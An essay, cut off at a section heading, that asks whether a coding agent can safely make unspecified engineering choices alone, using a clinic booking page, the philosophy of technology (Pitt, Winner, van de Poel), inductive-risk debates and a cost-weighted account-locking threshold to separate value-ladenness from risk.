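# Are there value-neutral engineering decisions that an AI agent can safely make alone?

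## The question and an example task

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. A coding agent is an AI agent that writes, tests and changes software, using much the same tools as a programmer to open and edit files, run the program and read the error messages. People often give a coding agent a short instruction, which leaves most of the details open, such as how long the program should wait for an answer, what it should record about the people who use it, and which devices it has to run on. These are engineering decisions, which are choices between ways of building or running a system, and leaving a setting at its default counts as one. The agent makes any engineering decisions that the instruction doesn't cover.

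Whether an engineering decision is free of values is a separate question from whether an agent can safely make it without asking anyone. Even if most of these decisions are purely technical, it doesn't follow that an agent can safely make them alone. A small, ordinary task is enough to show the difference.

### Seven choices in one task

Suppose a clinic's website has a page where patients look up their past appointments. It lists each visit, newest first, with the date, the clinician and any prescription. The clinic's doctors also open the page during consultations. The page has become slow, so a developer gives a coding agent a one-line instruction to make it load faster. An hour later the page is faster, and the agent has made seven choices that nobody specifically asked for.

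1. It split a long internal function in two. A function is a named block of code that does one job, and users never see it. With two shorter ones, the agent could time each half separately.
2. It replaced the sorting routine, the code that puts the visits in date order, with a faster one.
3. It stored finished pages in a shared cache. A cache is a store of ready-made results: when a request comes in for a page that the server has built before, the server hands out the saved copy and skips the work. "Shared" means that one store serves all visitors.
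4. It set the server to write each request to a log, a running record of events that engineers consult when they want to know what a program did. Each line holds the time, the address of the page and the account that asked for it.
5. It kept those logs for 90 days. The agent never typed that number. It is the logging tool's default, the value that applies when nobody sets another.
6. It dropped support for old browsers. They need extra code to display the page, and without that code the download is smaller.
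7. It gave up on connections slower than two seconds. Such a limit is a timeout, the longest a program waits before it stops trying. A patient with a weak phone signal now gets an error message where the page used to appear eventually.

Work on speed can also have a less obvious effect, because the time a program takes can give information away. Security engineers call this kind of unintended signal a side channel. If the clinic's login form looks up the email address first and runs the slow password check only when the address belongs to a patient, a wrong password takes a little longer to fail for a patient than for anyone else. Someone with a list of addresses and a program that times the responses can then find out which of them are registered at the clinic, even though the error message is the same in both cases and the form works as its designer intended.

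A human programmer given the same instruction might have made the same seven choices, and programmers have always filled in what their instructions left out. But someone who works at the clinic probably knows that many of its patients are old, or has a colleague who does, while the agent has only the code and a one-sentence instruction. The developer who receives the result sees a faster page and a list of changed lines, in which ethical choices "look like implementation details" (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *(No) Separation of Concerns*).

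### Neutral and safe are different questions

An interest is something that matters to a person or group affected by a decision, such as privacy, safety, equal access, speed or cost. A decision is value-laden when the better option depends on how one weighs those interests against each other.

By that definition, some very small choices are value-laden. Say the agent also has to pick how many visits the page shows before the patient must press a "show more" button. Showing ten makes the page load faster, which helps patients on slow connections, while showing twenty saves a click for patients with long histories, who tend to be sicker. The agent can't use a speed test to determine which number is better, because the two groups want different things and someone has to decide whose convenience matters more. Yet the choice is nearly harmless, because whoever loses out presses a button once more,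 the result is easy to see, and a developer can change the number in a minute. Making the agent stop and ask about it would waste the developer's time.

The sorting routine is the reverse case. Everyone at the clinic agrees that it should put the newest visit at the top. The old routine was slow because it converted each date from text, such as "28/01/2026", into a calendar date before comparing it. Imagine that the agent's replacement skips the conversion and compares the text character by character. It gives the right order on three test visits from the same month. On a real patient's history, it puts 28 January above 2 November of the same year, because "28/01/2026" starts with a 2 and "02/11/2026" starts with a 0. A doctor standing in for a colleague assumes the top line is the latest visit and renews the January dose of a blood thinner, which the colleague had halved in November.

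That patient could bleed to death, which makes this mistake the most dangerous thing in the example so far. The mistake is purely technical, because nobody has a reason to prefer the wrong order, however they weigh speed against privacy or cost.

Such mistakes can also happen outside the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a command an agent runs while working can delete data, and a file it reads can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the finished program. An agent that emptied the wrong folder to make room for its speed tests could destroy the clinic's records and still deliver flawless code.

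So whether an agent can safely make a decision alone depends on how reliable it is at that sort of work and how much damage a bad choice would do, which in turn depends on whether somebody would notice in time to undo it. Working developers seem to see it similarly. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and asked what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Reliability came up, but more than half of the responses also called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible, meaning that the agent can touch only certain things, that people can see what it does, or that they can undo it. These properties all limit damage, and an agent could have every one of them while making heavily value-laden choices. For example, if it worked on a copy of the clinic's website filled with invented patients, it could keep the logs for 90 days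 or 90 years without hurting anyone.

The question about values matters as well as risk, because the two kinds of trouble have different remedies. More skill and better testing will reduce the number of botched sorting routines, but neither does much to settle whether 90 days is the right time to keep a log. A good test can catch a wrong sort order, but it can catch a log kept too long only if somebody has already decided what "too long" means. An agent that never made a coding error would still need to know how this clinic weighs its engineers' wish to trace old faults against its patients' wish that nobody keep a record of when they looked up their visits. It might find the answer in a written policy, if the clinic has one. Otherwise, it has to get the answer from someone authorized to speak for the clinic.

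### Why the question matters now

In September 2026, more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers store code and work on it together, began as an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026). A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project, and it is usually the point at which another person reviews them. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts the September total at about 110 million agent-drafted requests, roughly six times the number in March. These counts don't measure the software's quality. But if each draft contained just one choice that nobody had specified, rather than the seven in the clinic task, agents proposed answers to about 110 million such choices that month.

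Coding agents are especially common in new projects. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, searched 12,794 projects created since the end of August 2025 for traces of agents, such as configuration files and signed changes. They estimate that 72 to 76% of these projects had used an agent, compared with 26 to 33% of older projects. This matters especially for unspecified details, because someone picks a project's logging tool, cache and supported devices in its first months, and later developers tend not to change them.

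A person who later has to judge one of these decisions may not be able to tell that an agent made it, because many agents work under the developer's own name. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) identified 850,157 commits (saved sets of changes) involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a snapshot of public code from October 2025. A search for the agent's own account, the signal most adoption studies rely on, finds only 3.3% of them.

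Sending every open detail to a person would not solve the problem, because supervision is already hard work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers agreed that agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. They wanted agents to check in only at certain moments, and the clinic task shows how hard it is to specify the right ones. Of the respondents, 57% wanted a pause when instructions were ambiguous. That rule would probably have missed the logs, because "make it load faster" is a clear instruction that doesn't mention them. A larger share, 65%, wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. The clinic's website is in production, meaning that real users depend on it, so a strict reading of this rule would stop the agent at all seven choices, including the split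 function.

How much an agent decides alone currently seems to depend a good deal on who supervises it. Wu and colleagues had developers rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, on a scale from close supervision to independent work. The activity made some difference, with 53% of developers giving testing a high rating and 34% giving planning one. But differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. This doesn't prove that developers ignore what is at stake, because the remaining 70% could partly reflect developers sensibly varying autonomy between activities, and an activity as broad as testing includes many different decisions. Still, two clinics could plausibly give the same agent the same task and let it decide quite different things.

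Both clinics would benefit if some engineering decisions were value-neutral. For those decisions, they could stop asking whose interests should win and worry only about mistakes, which tests, backups and restricted access can help with. Finding out whether any such decisions exist requires a test for neutrality, which can then be applied to the kinds of decision in the clinic task: internal changes to the code, caching, logging and data retention, performance and compatibility. It makes sense to set the limits of delegation only after that, because a neutral decision may still be too dangerous to leave to an agent, and some decisions that involve values may be too trivial to bring to a person.

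## Whether technical things and technical choices can be free of values

People who think some engineering is free of values usually defend this in one of two ways. Some hold that only the people who use tools have values, so a cache or a timeout can't be good or bad in itself. Others hold that values come in when a client or manager sets the goal, and that finding the best means to it is purely technical. If either view were right, the clinic's developer could type "make it load faster" and leave the rest to the agent without handing over any decision about whose interests come first.

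### The neutrality thesis

The neutrality thesis holds that technical artefacts contain no values and that only their uses are good or bad. Most philosophers of technology reject it, but it is still found among engineers and computer science students, as Heyndels (2023) notes in *Technology and Neutrality*. Its most explicit defender is the philosopher Joseph Pitt, in his 2014 chapter "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) quotes Pitt's claim that artefacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values".

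For Pitt, a value is somebody's endorsement of a state of affairs they prefer, which moves them to act. Bridges can't endorse anything, so on this view they have no values. Pitt challenges his critics to point to the value in an engineering drawing. The plan of an overpass gives its height and the depth of its roadbed as numbers, and nothing on the paper marks one as a value and the other as a mere measurement. The same is true of the clinic's timeout, which is a 2 among other numbers in a settings file.

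Pitt also points out that people see different values in the same object. Virginia Tech's football stadium means prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to the players, so it is unclear whose values it contains. An object's effects can also go against its designer's wishes. If someone built low bridges to keep bus passengers away from a beach, and manufacturers responded by selling lower buses, the passengers would still get to the beach.

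Engineers often have to decide on incomplete evidence, for example whether a cheaper way of casting a concrete ceiling is safe enough to use. How much evidence they demand depends on how they weigh safety against cost, a problem philosophers call inductive risk. In his last argument, Pitt accepts that such decisions reflect values, but he argues that it is trivial to say so because all human decisions do.

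For anyone deciding what to delegate, that concession matters more than the thesis. Even if Pitt is right that the 2 in the settings file contains no value, the agent still chose 2 over 10, and its choice determined whether a patient with a weak signal could see her appointments. The neutrality thesis is about finished things, so it doesn't settle whether an agent can be trusted with such choices. In *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), the collection in which Pitt's chapter appeared, Kroes and Verbeek describe a traditional view in ethics that only acts and the people who perform them can be good, bad or neutral. On that view, calling a gun neutral is as confused as calling it evil. Someone who holds it has to judge the act of choosing the timeout, and can't excuse that act by calling the timeout a neutral object.

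### The division of labour

The idea that clients choose ends and engineers find means is about choices, so it bears more directly on delegation. Van de Poel (2001), in *Investigating Ethical Issues in Engineering Design*, describes it as a division of labour. On this view, politicians, managers and customers set the goals and requirements, and engineers look for the best technical solution. The engineers' task is supposed to be morally neutral, with moral questions returning only when people start to use the result.

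Van de Poel objects that requirements rarely single out one solution. Designers often can't list all the possible solutions, or can't rank them on a single scale. Usually no solution fully meets every requirement, so designers have to decide which requirement to relax and by how much.

His main example is the refrigerator. Until the 1990s, household refrigerators commonly used the coolant CFC 12, which damages the ozone layer. As governments moved to ban it, engineers looked for a replacement that was nonflammable, nontoxic and did little harm to the ozone layer or the climate. Among the chemicals that looked most promising, those with more hydrogen atoms did less harm to the atmosphere but burned more easily. In 1987 two engineers at the US National Bureau of Standards drew a triangular chart of the candidates and left blank the region they considered acceptable on every count. The edges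 of that region depended on how much fire risk the two engineers would accept to avoid a given amount of damage to the atmosphere, even though the chart looked like a piece of chemistry.

The industry put its effort into a chemical from that region, HFC 134a, partly because it was expensive and chemical companies could patent parts of its production. Over a century, it warms the climate about 1,300 times as much as the same amount of carbon dioxide. Environmental groups wanted more research on flammable alternatives such as HFC 152a, which warms it 140 times as much as carbon dioxide, and argued that a refrigerator with a flammable coolant could still be safe. In August 1992 Greenpeace and Foron, a firm from the former East Germany, collected more than 50,000 orders for a refrigerator cooled with hydrocarbons. The main German manufacturers switched to a hydrocarbon within months, and the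 Greenpeace model passed its German safety approval that December. The engineers had seen their rule that coolants must not burn as part of the technical problem, but many of the people affected didn't share it.

People who agree on a goal may still have to choose how to measure success. A refrigerator warms the climate by leaking coolant and using electricity. A coolant that does less direct harm but needs more electricity can cause less total warming than another over 20 years but more over 500. Whoever picks the number of years also decides how much weight to give people in later centuries.

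The instruction "Make it load faster" has the same gap. If the agent measures the average time of the pages that finish loading, its two-second timeout will improve the score, because the slowest loads now end in an error and drop out of the average. If it measures how many patients see their appointments within ten seconds, the same timeout will lower the score. The developer's goal allows either measure, so the agent's choice determines whether patients on bad connections are counted.

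Van de Poel concludes only that nobody can completely separate the technical and ethical sides of design, which does not prove that every technical choice involves a moral one. He says there may be more moral agreement about small, everyday design work than about coolants, although he found hardly any research on this. He also accepts that it may be practical to leave some decisions to engineers, because outsiders lack the expertise, provided that the engineers answer for those decisions to the people affected. If an agent makes the decision, the clinic or its developer would have to answer for it.

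### Winner's bridges

The most famous argument that things can have politics is made in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980). Langdon Winner, a political theorist, describes about two hundred overpasses above the parkways of Long Island, near New York City. Some leave as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses of the time were twelve feet tall. Robert Moses directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, and Winner, citing Robert Caro's biography of him, writes that he wanted the overpasses low. White people with cars could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park, while poor and Black people, who normally travelled by bus, could not get there by the parkways. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. On Winner's account, the overpasses reflected Moses's prejudice and continued to separate people by race and class long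 after his political alliances fell apart.

In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges calls the story counterfactual. He traces it to two of Caro's interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with Lee Koppelman, a planner who spoke to Caro almost half a century after the event and remembered noticing how low the bridges were. Buses could reach the beaches by many other roads. Joerges also shows how the story grew as scholars retold it. In one German article, Moses is an architect and the parkways are the only way to the beach.

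Steve Woolgar, another sociologist, had already complained in 1991 that Winner treated a disputable effect of the bridges as a settled fact. In 1999 he and Geoff Cooper replied to Joerges with a paper whose title places the bridges among the "urban legends" of science and technology studies. Joerges (1999) answered them in *Scams Cannot be Busted*. Woolgar wanted scholars to study the competing versions of the story, but Joerges thought this lost sight of the actual bridges and buses. Winner kept the story in his preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, still relying on Koppelman's recollection as Caro reported it. Philosophers also continue to use it. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), for example, discuss the bridges before turning to social media algorithms.

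If the history is wrong, Winner loses his best example of a designer who deliberately built a prejudice into a structure. Heyndels replies that the example doesn't have to be true. The neutrality thesis is that artefacts *cannot* carry values, so a merely possible case is enough to refute it. The logic seems right, but it is little help to a clinic that wants to know how software actually affects patients.

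Winner's other cases are more useful here, because several of them involve no bad intention. In the 1970s disabled Americans pointed out how many buses, buildings and pavements they couldn't use. Mostly, the designers hadn't thought about disabled people. Winner also describes a machine, developed at the University of California, that harvests tomatoes in a single pass. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but at more than $50,000 each it made sense only for very large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost by the end of the decade. Nobody has shown that the inventors wanted these results. A coding agent that drops support for old browsers is much more like these designers than like Winner's Moses.

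The dispute over the bridges shows that anyone who claims a technical choice shuts people out has to check what else those people could do. A low bridge keeps bus passengers off a beach only if their buses have no other road. Similarly, dropping support for old browsers cuts a patient off from her records only if she has no newer device and can't get the same information by phone.

### How a thing could carry a value

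Critics of the neutrality thesis still need to explain what it means for a thing to carry a value. A small default setting is a good test of their answers. Suppose the clinic's login form has a box marked "keep me signed in", and the agent ticks it by default because patients who stay signed in skip the slow password check and reach their appointments sooner. This is convenient on a patient's own phone, but on a computer that a couple share, it lets a husband see when his wife visited the clinic and what she was prescribed.

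Van de Poel and Kroes, in the same collection as Pitt, argue that an artefact embodies a value if its designed features can help to bring that value about, and can do so because someone designed it with that value in mind. A sea dike embodies safety because its function is to protect people from floods and engineers design it to safety norms. A kitchen knife may help someone to eat and stay healthy, but its function is cutting, so it doesn't embody health. An artefact can embody a value without bringing it about in practice, so a dike that embodies safety may still fail to keep people safe.

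The ticked box plausibly embodies convenience, because the agent set it up to save patients time. But nobody designed it to expose anyone, and van de Poel and Kroes usually ascribe a value to a thing because of its side effects only if the designer intended them. On their account, then, the wife's loss of privacy doesn't affect which values the box embodies. The account helps even less if the box came already ticked in a ready-made login tool and the agent left it that way, because it is then unclear who designed it for any purpose at this clinic. This doesn't show that the box is neutral, because van de Poel and Kroes present their conditions as sufficient for embodying a value and leave open whether they are necessary.

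The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks that an artefact carries a value when it makes valuable actions more likely. His account relies on affordances, which are the actions that a thing makes possible or more likely for a particular user. An adult can write at a desk, for example, while an animal can shelter under it. Klenk rejects the view that designers' intentions fix an artefact's value, because the value could then never change, however people came to use the artefact. Two physically identical devices would also carry different values if their makers had different purposes. *Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon 2021) extends Klenk's account and adds that some affordances encourage an action more strongly than others. One of its examples is the default for UK workplace pensions. When the UK changed it so that employees were enrolled unless they opted out, participation among eligible private-sector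 workers rose by 37%.

The idea of an affordance works better for the ticked box. The tick makes patients more likely to stay signed in, whatever the agent intended and whether it set the default or left it alone. But the same tick lets the patient get to her records faster and lets her husband look at them, and the idea of an affordance gives no way to weigh one against the other. It is also hard to apply to settings that users never see. Keeping logs for 90 days doesn't let a patient do anything, so to find an affordance there, one has to consider whoever can open the logs.

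Heyndels argues that Pitt finds no value in the engineering drawing because he treats an artefact as only a physical object, with a size and a weight. But a purely physical description of a hammer leaves out whether it is a good hammer or a broken one, which depends on what hammers are for. A full description has to include functions and intentions, and researchers know how to discover both, as when biologists work out what hearts do or historians work out what planners wanted. If people designed a thing for a bad purpose and mostly use it that way, it carries a bad value. Heyndels also counts some unintended functions, where a thing contributes to a harmful larger system. An HP camera, for instance, followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's.

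So the ticked box can have one function the agent intended, saving time, and another it didn't, helping a controlling husband keep watch. But nearly everything contributes to something. Heyndels himself remarks that the water bottle on someone's desk contributes to their sports club and to the global economy. Someone first has to decide which contributions matter. That is easy in his own examples, because hardly anyone would defend the inequalities they involve. It is harder with the box, which also helps patients who struggle to remember passwords. The clinic would want to know whether the box does more good than harm, and a list of its functions doesn't settle that.

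Under Miller's more cautious rule, a thing embodies the value in a value-laden function if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well and those features have no other reasonable justification. City benches with high bars between the seats probably qualify, since the bars stop homeless people from lying down. The rule doesn't cover the ticked box, because saving time is a reasonable justification. It probably doesn't cover most questionable defaults either, for the same reason.

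Miller has a stronger argument against Pitt's claim that values in technology are trivial. He points out that things last, and that they keep the effects of a decision in place after the people who made it have gone or changed their minds. Engineers could have designed the New York subway for wheelchair users at the start, but to do it now they would have to dig much of it up. Software can be just as hard to change. In 2016 the systems that controlled the US nuclear arsenal still ran on 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks. Old programs fill up with small fixes whose purpose nobody remembers, so their owners are afraid to replace them. If the agent's ticked box survives that long, it will still sign patients in by default when nobody at the clinic knows why.

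### Pitt's reply and the three senses of neutrality

Pitt could answer all four of these accounts similarly. On each account, the value that the ticked box embodies depends on what somebody wanted or on what the box leads people to do. Once the clinic knows that the agent wanted to save time and that a husband read his wife's records, it learns nothing more from hearing that the box "embodies" a value. Tollon makes a similar point against van de Poel and Kroes, arguing that if designers' intentions are what count, the values seem to be in the designers' minds. Pitt could call Miller's subway an old decision with long-lasting effects.

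He also worries that talk of values in things gives people an excuse. "You can't blame the machine," he writes, because somebody chose to use it. The worry fits coding agents rather well, since a clinic could easily tell the wife that the software came that way. Miller replies that people use the neutrality thesis as an excuse too. Arms dealers call their weapons neutral tools, and Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, presented himself at Nuremberg as someone who handled technical matters and left politics to others.

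Pitt's reply is hard to refute on the question of what artefacts contain, but that question doesn't have to be settled before deciding what an agent may do alone. "Neutral" can describe the artefact, the reasons for the choice, or its effects on other people, and a choice can be neutral in one of these senses but not in the others.

The agent dropped support for old browsers to make the download smaller. Its motive was neutral because it involved no opinion about elderly patients, but the effect was to favour patients with new devices over patients with old ones. Conversely, a programmer might split a colleague's function in two out of spite, so that the colleague's name no longer appears beside the code. That motive is not neutral, but if the program behaves exactly as before, the change makes no difference to any patient.

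Tollon borrows a starker example of the difference between reasons and effects from the philosophers Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn. A terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, meaning to set off an atomic bomb. Ten million people die if the bomb is there, but nobody is hurt if someone has sold him an empty suitcase. His intention and the movement of his finger are the same in both cases. Peterson and Spahn defend only a weak version of the neutrality thesis, and they accept that technology can change the moral assessment of an act by changing its consequences.

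The effects of a technical choice matter most in deciding whether to delegate it. A person deciding whether the agent may drop support for old browsers without asking needs to know which patients will lose access to the page. A patient whose tablet no longer opens it is affected in the same way whether the agent's reason was download size, dislike of old people or nothing. A reviewer who discovers the change a month later also needs to know its effects to decide whether to reverse it.

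The reasons for a choice still matter. If a manager shortened the timeout to deter patients from a poor rural district, that would be wrong even if the district's connections turned out to be fast enough, and it would be a good reason not to trust the manager with the next setting. But an innocent reason doesn't make a choice safe to delegate. In Winner's better-supported cases, people with innocent reasons caused most of the harm.

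Effects also depend on where people use the software. The ticked box exposes nobody if patients can reach the page only from their own locked phones. If many of them use the computers at the public library, it could expose several people a day. The code is the same in both cases, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether the setting is neutral. The reviewer has to know who will use the page, on what devices, and what they could lose.

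## A test for neutrality that a reviewer can apply

A reviewer who knows who uses the clinic's page, and what they could lose, still needs a way to tell whether a choice depended on values. This is hardest when the choice looks like statistics. Suppose the agent also protects the login form against people who guess passwords. Its code estimates, from signs such as the number of wrong passwords, the probability that a login attempt comes from an attacker, and locks the account if that probability is high enough. Estimating the probability is a technical problem, but deciding what counts as "high enough" is a different kind of problem, and philosophers of science have argued about decisions like it since the 1950s.

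### Rudner's argument

Inductive risk, discussed earlier with the concrete ceiling, is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence, when either error would have consequences that matter to someone. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) uses it to argue that scientists make value judgements as part of their job, and not only when choosing what to study. Part of that job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.

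In Rudner's factory examples, someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should demand much more evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles. He thought the point also applied to statistical cut-offs such as the 5% significance level, at which a test raises a false alarm in one out of twenty cases where there is nothing to find. Most researchers don't weigh up that number. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, notes that it usually comes from the field's tradition or the statistics software, much as the clinic's 90 days came from the logging tool.

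A coding agent accepts hypotheses all the time. When it replaced the sorting routine, it accepted the hypothesis that the new one puts visits in the right order, based on three test visits. That much evidence might be enough for a page of canteen menus, but it wasn't enough for prescriptions. The sorting mistake was purely technical, but deciding when to stop testing involves values, because it means weighing the time and money needed for more tests against the risk to patients.

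### Leaving the judgement to someone else

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. For example, the evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus could be good enough for a vet to give it to monkeys but not for a doctor to give it to children. A single verdict would fail one of them, and applying the strictest standard would deny the vet an adequate vaccine. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report how probable it is that the batch is free of active virus, and let the doctor and the vet each decide what to do.

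Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept the hypothesis that the probability has that value, and the evidence for that hypothesis is incomplete too. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his view. He also admitted that his picture looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

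Isaac Levi, another philosopher, answered Rudner differently in 1960. He held that scientists can accept hypotheses, but he separated deciding what to believe from deciding what to do. A scientist can believe that the batch is safe, by standards that serve only the search for truth, and still refuse to inject a child with it. Levi thought that only the decision about what to do needs a moral judgement.

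Heather Douglas, the best-known defender of Rudner's conclusion today, points out in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that scientists make uncertain judgements long before they reach a conclusion. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours on slides of their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Calling a doubtful slide healthy makes dioxin look safer, which can lead to weaker rules, while calling it cancerous risks needless regulation. In principle, scientists could attach a probability to each judgement and carry it through to the final result, but Douglas argues that this is often impractical and that they would still have to decide whether the probabilities were reliable enough. Steele, in *The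 scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but reaches Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

Neither Jeffrey's reply nor Levi's helps an agent that locks accounts, though philosophers still disagree about whether they can keep values out of science. Levi thought that moral judgement comes in when somebody acts, and locking an account is an act. Jeffrey pointed out that someone who bets on whether the ice on a lake is thick enough can stake more or less money, depending on how confident they are, but someone who skates on it can't arrange to fall in only part way. The agent is in the skater's position. It could add a milder option, such as texting the patient a code, but then it would have to decide how suspicious a login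 must be before it sends one.

Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, considers whether Jeffrey's reply could apply to software in general. One of her cases is COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its makers can say that the program only supplies a score and the judge decides, but Johnson mentions evidence that such scores sway judges. More importantly, she observes that most machine-learning programs do more than output a probability, because people use them to sort, label and decide.

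Jeffrey's reply does describe a way for an agent to leave the value judgement to someone else. The agent can report that a login has a 30% chance of being an attack, or build the lock and let the clinic set the threshold. If it puts in its own number "for now" and the code goes live, it has made the judgement itself.

This doesn't mean that every technical decision is value-laden. Douglas accepts that values play little or no role when people can hardly imagine any uncertainty, or when nobody could foresee the consequences of an error.

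### When to lock an account

The locking decision is simple enough to work out exactly. Let p be the probability that a login attempt comes from an attacker, C_fp the harm from locking out a real patient (a false positive), and C_fn the harm from letting an attacker in (a false negative). Assume that correct decisions do no harm.

If the agent locks the account, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If it leaves the account open, the expected cost is p × C_fn. Locking is the cheaper option when

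(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

Adding p × C_fp to both sides gives C_fp < p × (C_fp + C_fn), and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

The agent should lock the account whenever p is above that threshold. Programmers usually credit this rule to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which covers decisions where different errors carry different penalties.

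A sexual health clinic might think that letting a stranger read a patient's records is nine times as bad as locking a patient out for an afternoon. If the harm of a lockout is 1 and the harm of a break-in is 9, the clinic should lock an account when the probability of an attack is above 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. At another clinic, patients check their records every evening for their dose of blood thinner, and the staff think a lockout is four times as bad as a break-in. Their threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If a login has a 30% chance of being an attack, the first clinic should lock the account and the second should leave it open, even though they run the same software and agree on the probability.

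The agent can't find the right weights for a lockout and an intrusion by investigating. Only the ratio matters, since weights of 10 and 90 give the same threshold as 1 and 9, but even the ratio isn't a technical fact. The agent might learn that an average lockout lasts forty minutes and that an average intruder sees six years of visits, and still not know how many forty-minute lockouts are as bad as one intrusion. Converting everything into money doesn't solve this, because the clinic's bills for phone support and legal fees leave out most of what the patients suffer. A survey could show how patients weigh the two harms, but patients who have had a stalker will answer differently from patients who forget their passwords, and someone has to decide how to combine their answers.

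This decision is often hidden in a software default. Many classification tools flag a case when its probability passes 0.5, unless the programmer changes the setting. The rule gives 0.5 only when the two errors are equally bad, so an agent that leaves the default in place treats locking out a patient as no worse or better than letting in an attacker. The machine-learning library scikit-learn includes a tool that can search for a better threshold, but in the library's worked example the programmer has to supply the gains and costs.

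Aiming for accuracy doesn't avoid the problem. If one login in a thousand is an attack, a program that never locks an account is right 99.9% of the time but stops no attacks. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) describes the same failure in a program that tells every patient they don't have cancer. It also shows that how bad people consider each kind of error can affect how they build a model, as well as where they set its threshold. A bank that is keen to lend and a bank that is afraid of bad debts can train different models on identical records, because they set different penalties during training for rejecting a good borrower and accepting a bad one.

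Still, Karaca argues that measuring how well a finished model's predictions match the test data needs no social values. The agent can therefore count how many attackers and how many real patients each threshold would lock out, and give those counts to the clinic, without knowing how harmful each kind of error would be.

The rule also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, which can hide who suffers from them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. As Johnson explains, researchers then proved that a risk score can't in general satisfy three attractive standards of fairness at once: equal accuracy within each group, equal rates of false alarms and equal rates of misses. At the clinic, patients with a tremor probably mistype their passwords more often, so the lock would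 shut them out more often too, and the average harm per patient wouldn't show this.

### Choices that need no weights

A reviewer can sometimes compare two designs without knowing how harmful each kind of mistake is. If one password-guessing detector catches more attackers than another and also locks out fewer patients, it is better whichever mistake the clinic considers worse. If it catches more attackers but locks out more patients, the choice depends on how the clinic weighs the two mistakes. Karaca describes a standard chart for comparing models this way, with the share of real cases they catch on one axis and the share of harmless cases they wrongly flag on the other.

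In the easy case, one option dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on every listed interest and better on at least one. Suppose the developer asks the agent to add a map to the clinic's website, and the agent considers three designs.

| Design | Speed (load time) | Privacy (outside companies that learn of the visit) | Cost (per month) | Accessibility (works with a screen reader) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
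| Detailed picture | 1.2 seconds | 0 | £5 | No |
| Compressed picture with written directions | 0.4 seconds | 0 | £5 | Yes |
| Interactive map from an outside company | 0.9 seconds | 1 | £12 | Yes |

The compressed picture is faster than the detailed one, works with a screen reader, and matches it on privacy and cost. It is also faster, cheaper and more private than the interactive map, and equally accessible. It dominates both because it is at least as good on every interest and better on some, so nobody has to decide how much a second is worth in pounds, or how much privacy is worth in seconds. If a reviewer scored each design on each interest, multiplied the scores by any positive weights and added them up, the compressed picture would never come out behind.

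A reviewer could then add another interest, being able to read the street names when people enlarge the map. Compression blurs small letters, so the detailed picture is better for this. A patient with poor eyesight who doesn't use a screen reader may prefer to wait the extra 0.8 seconds for it. The compressed picture no longer dominates, so the agent has to weigh one patient's convenience against another's or find a better design, perhaps a compressed picture with a link to the detailed one.

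The accessibility column was already in the table, but it recorded only whether the map works for people who use screen readers. The reviewer therefore needs a list of people as well as a list of interests. Johnson gives the example of the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, although women on average process the drug differently. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should, and that many were still impaired when they drove the next morning. A table with a single column for "safety" would have missed this, because the same dose affected men and women differently.

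### Why no formula can do the weighing

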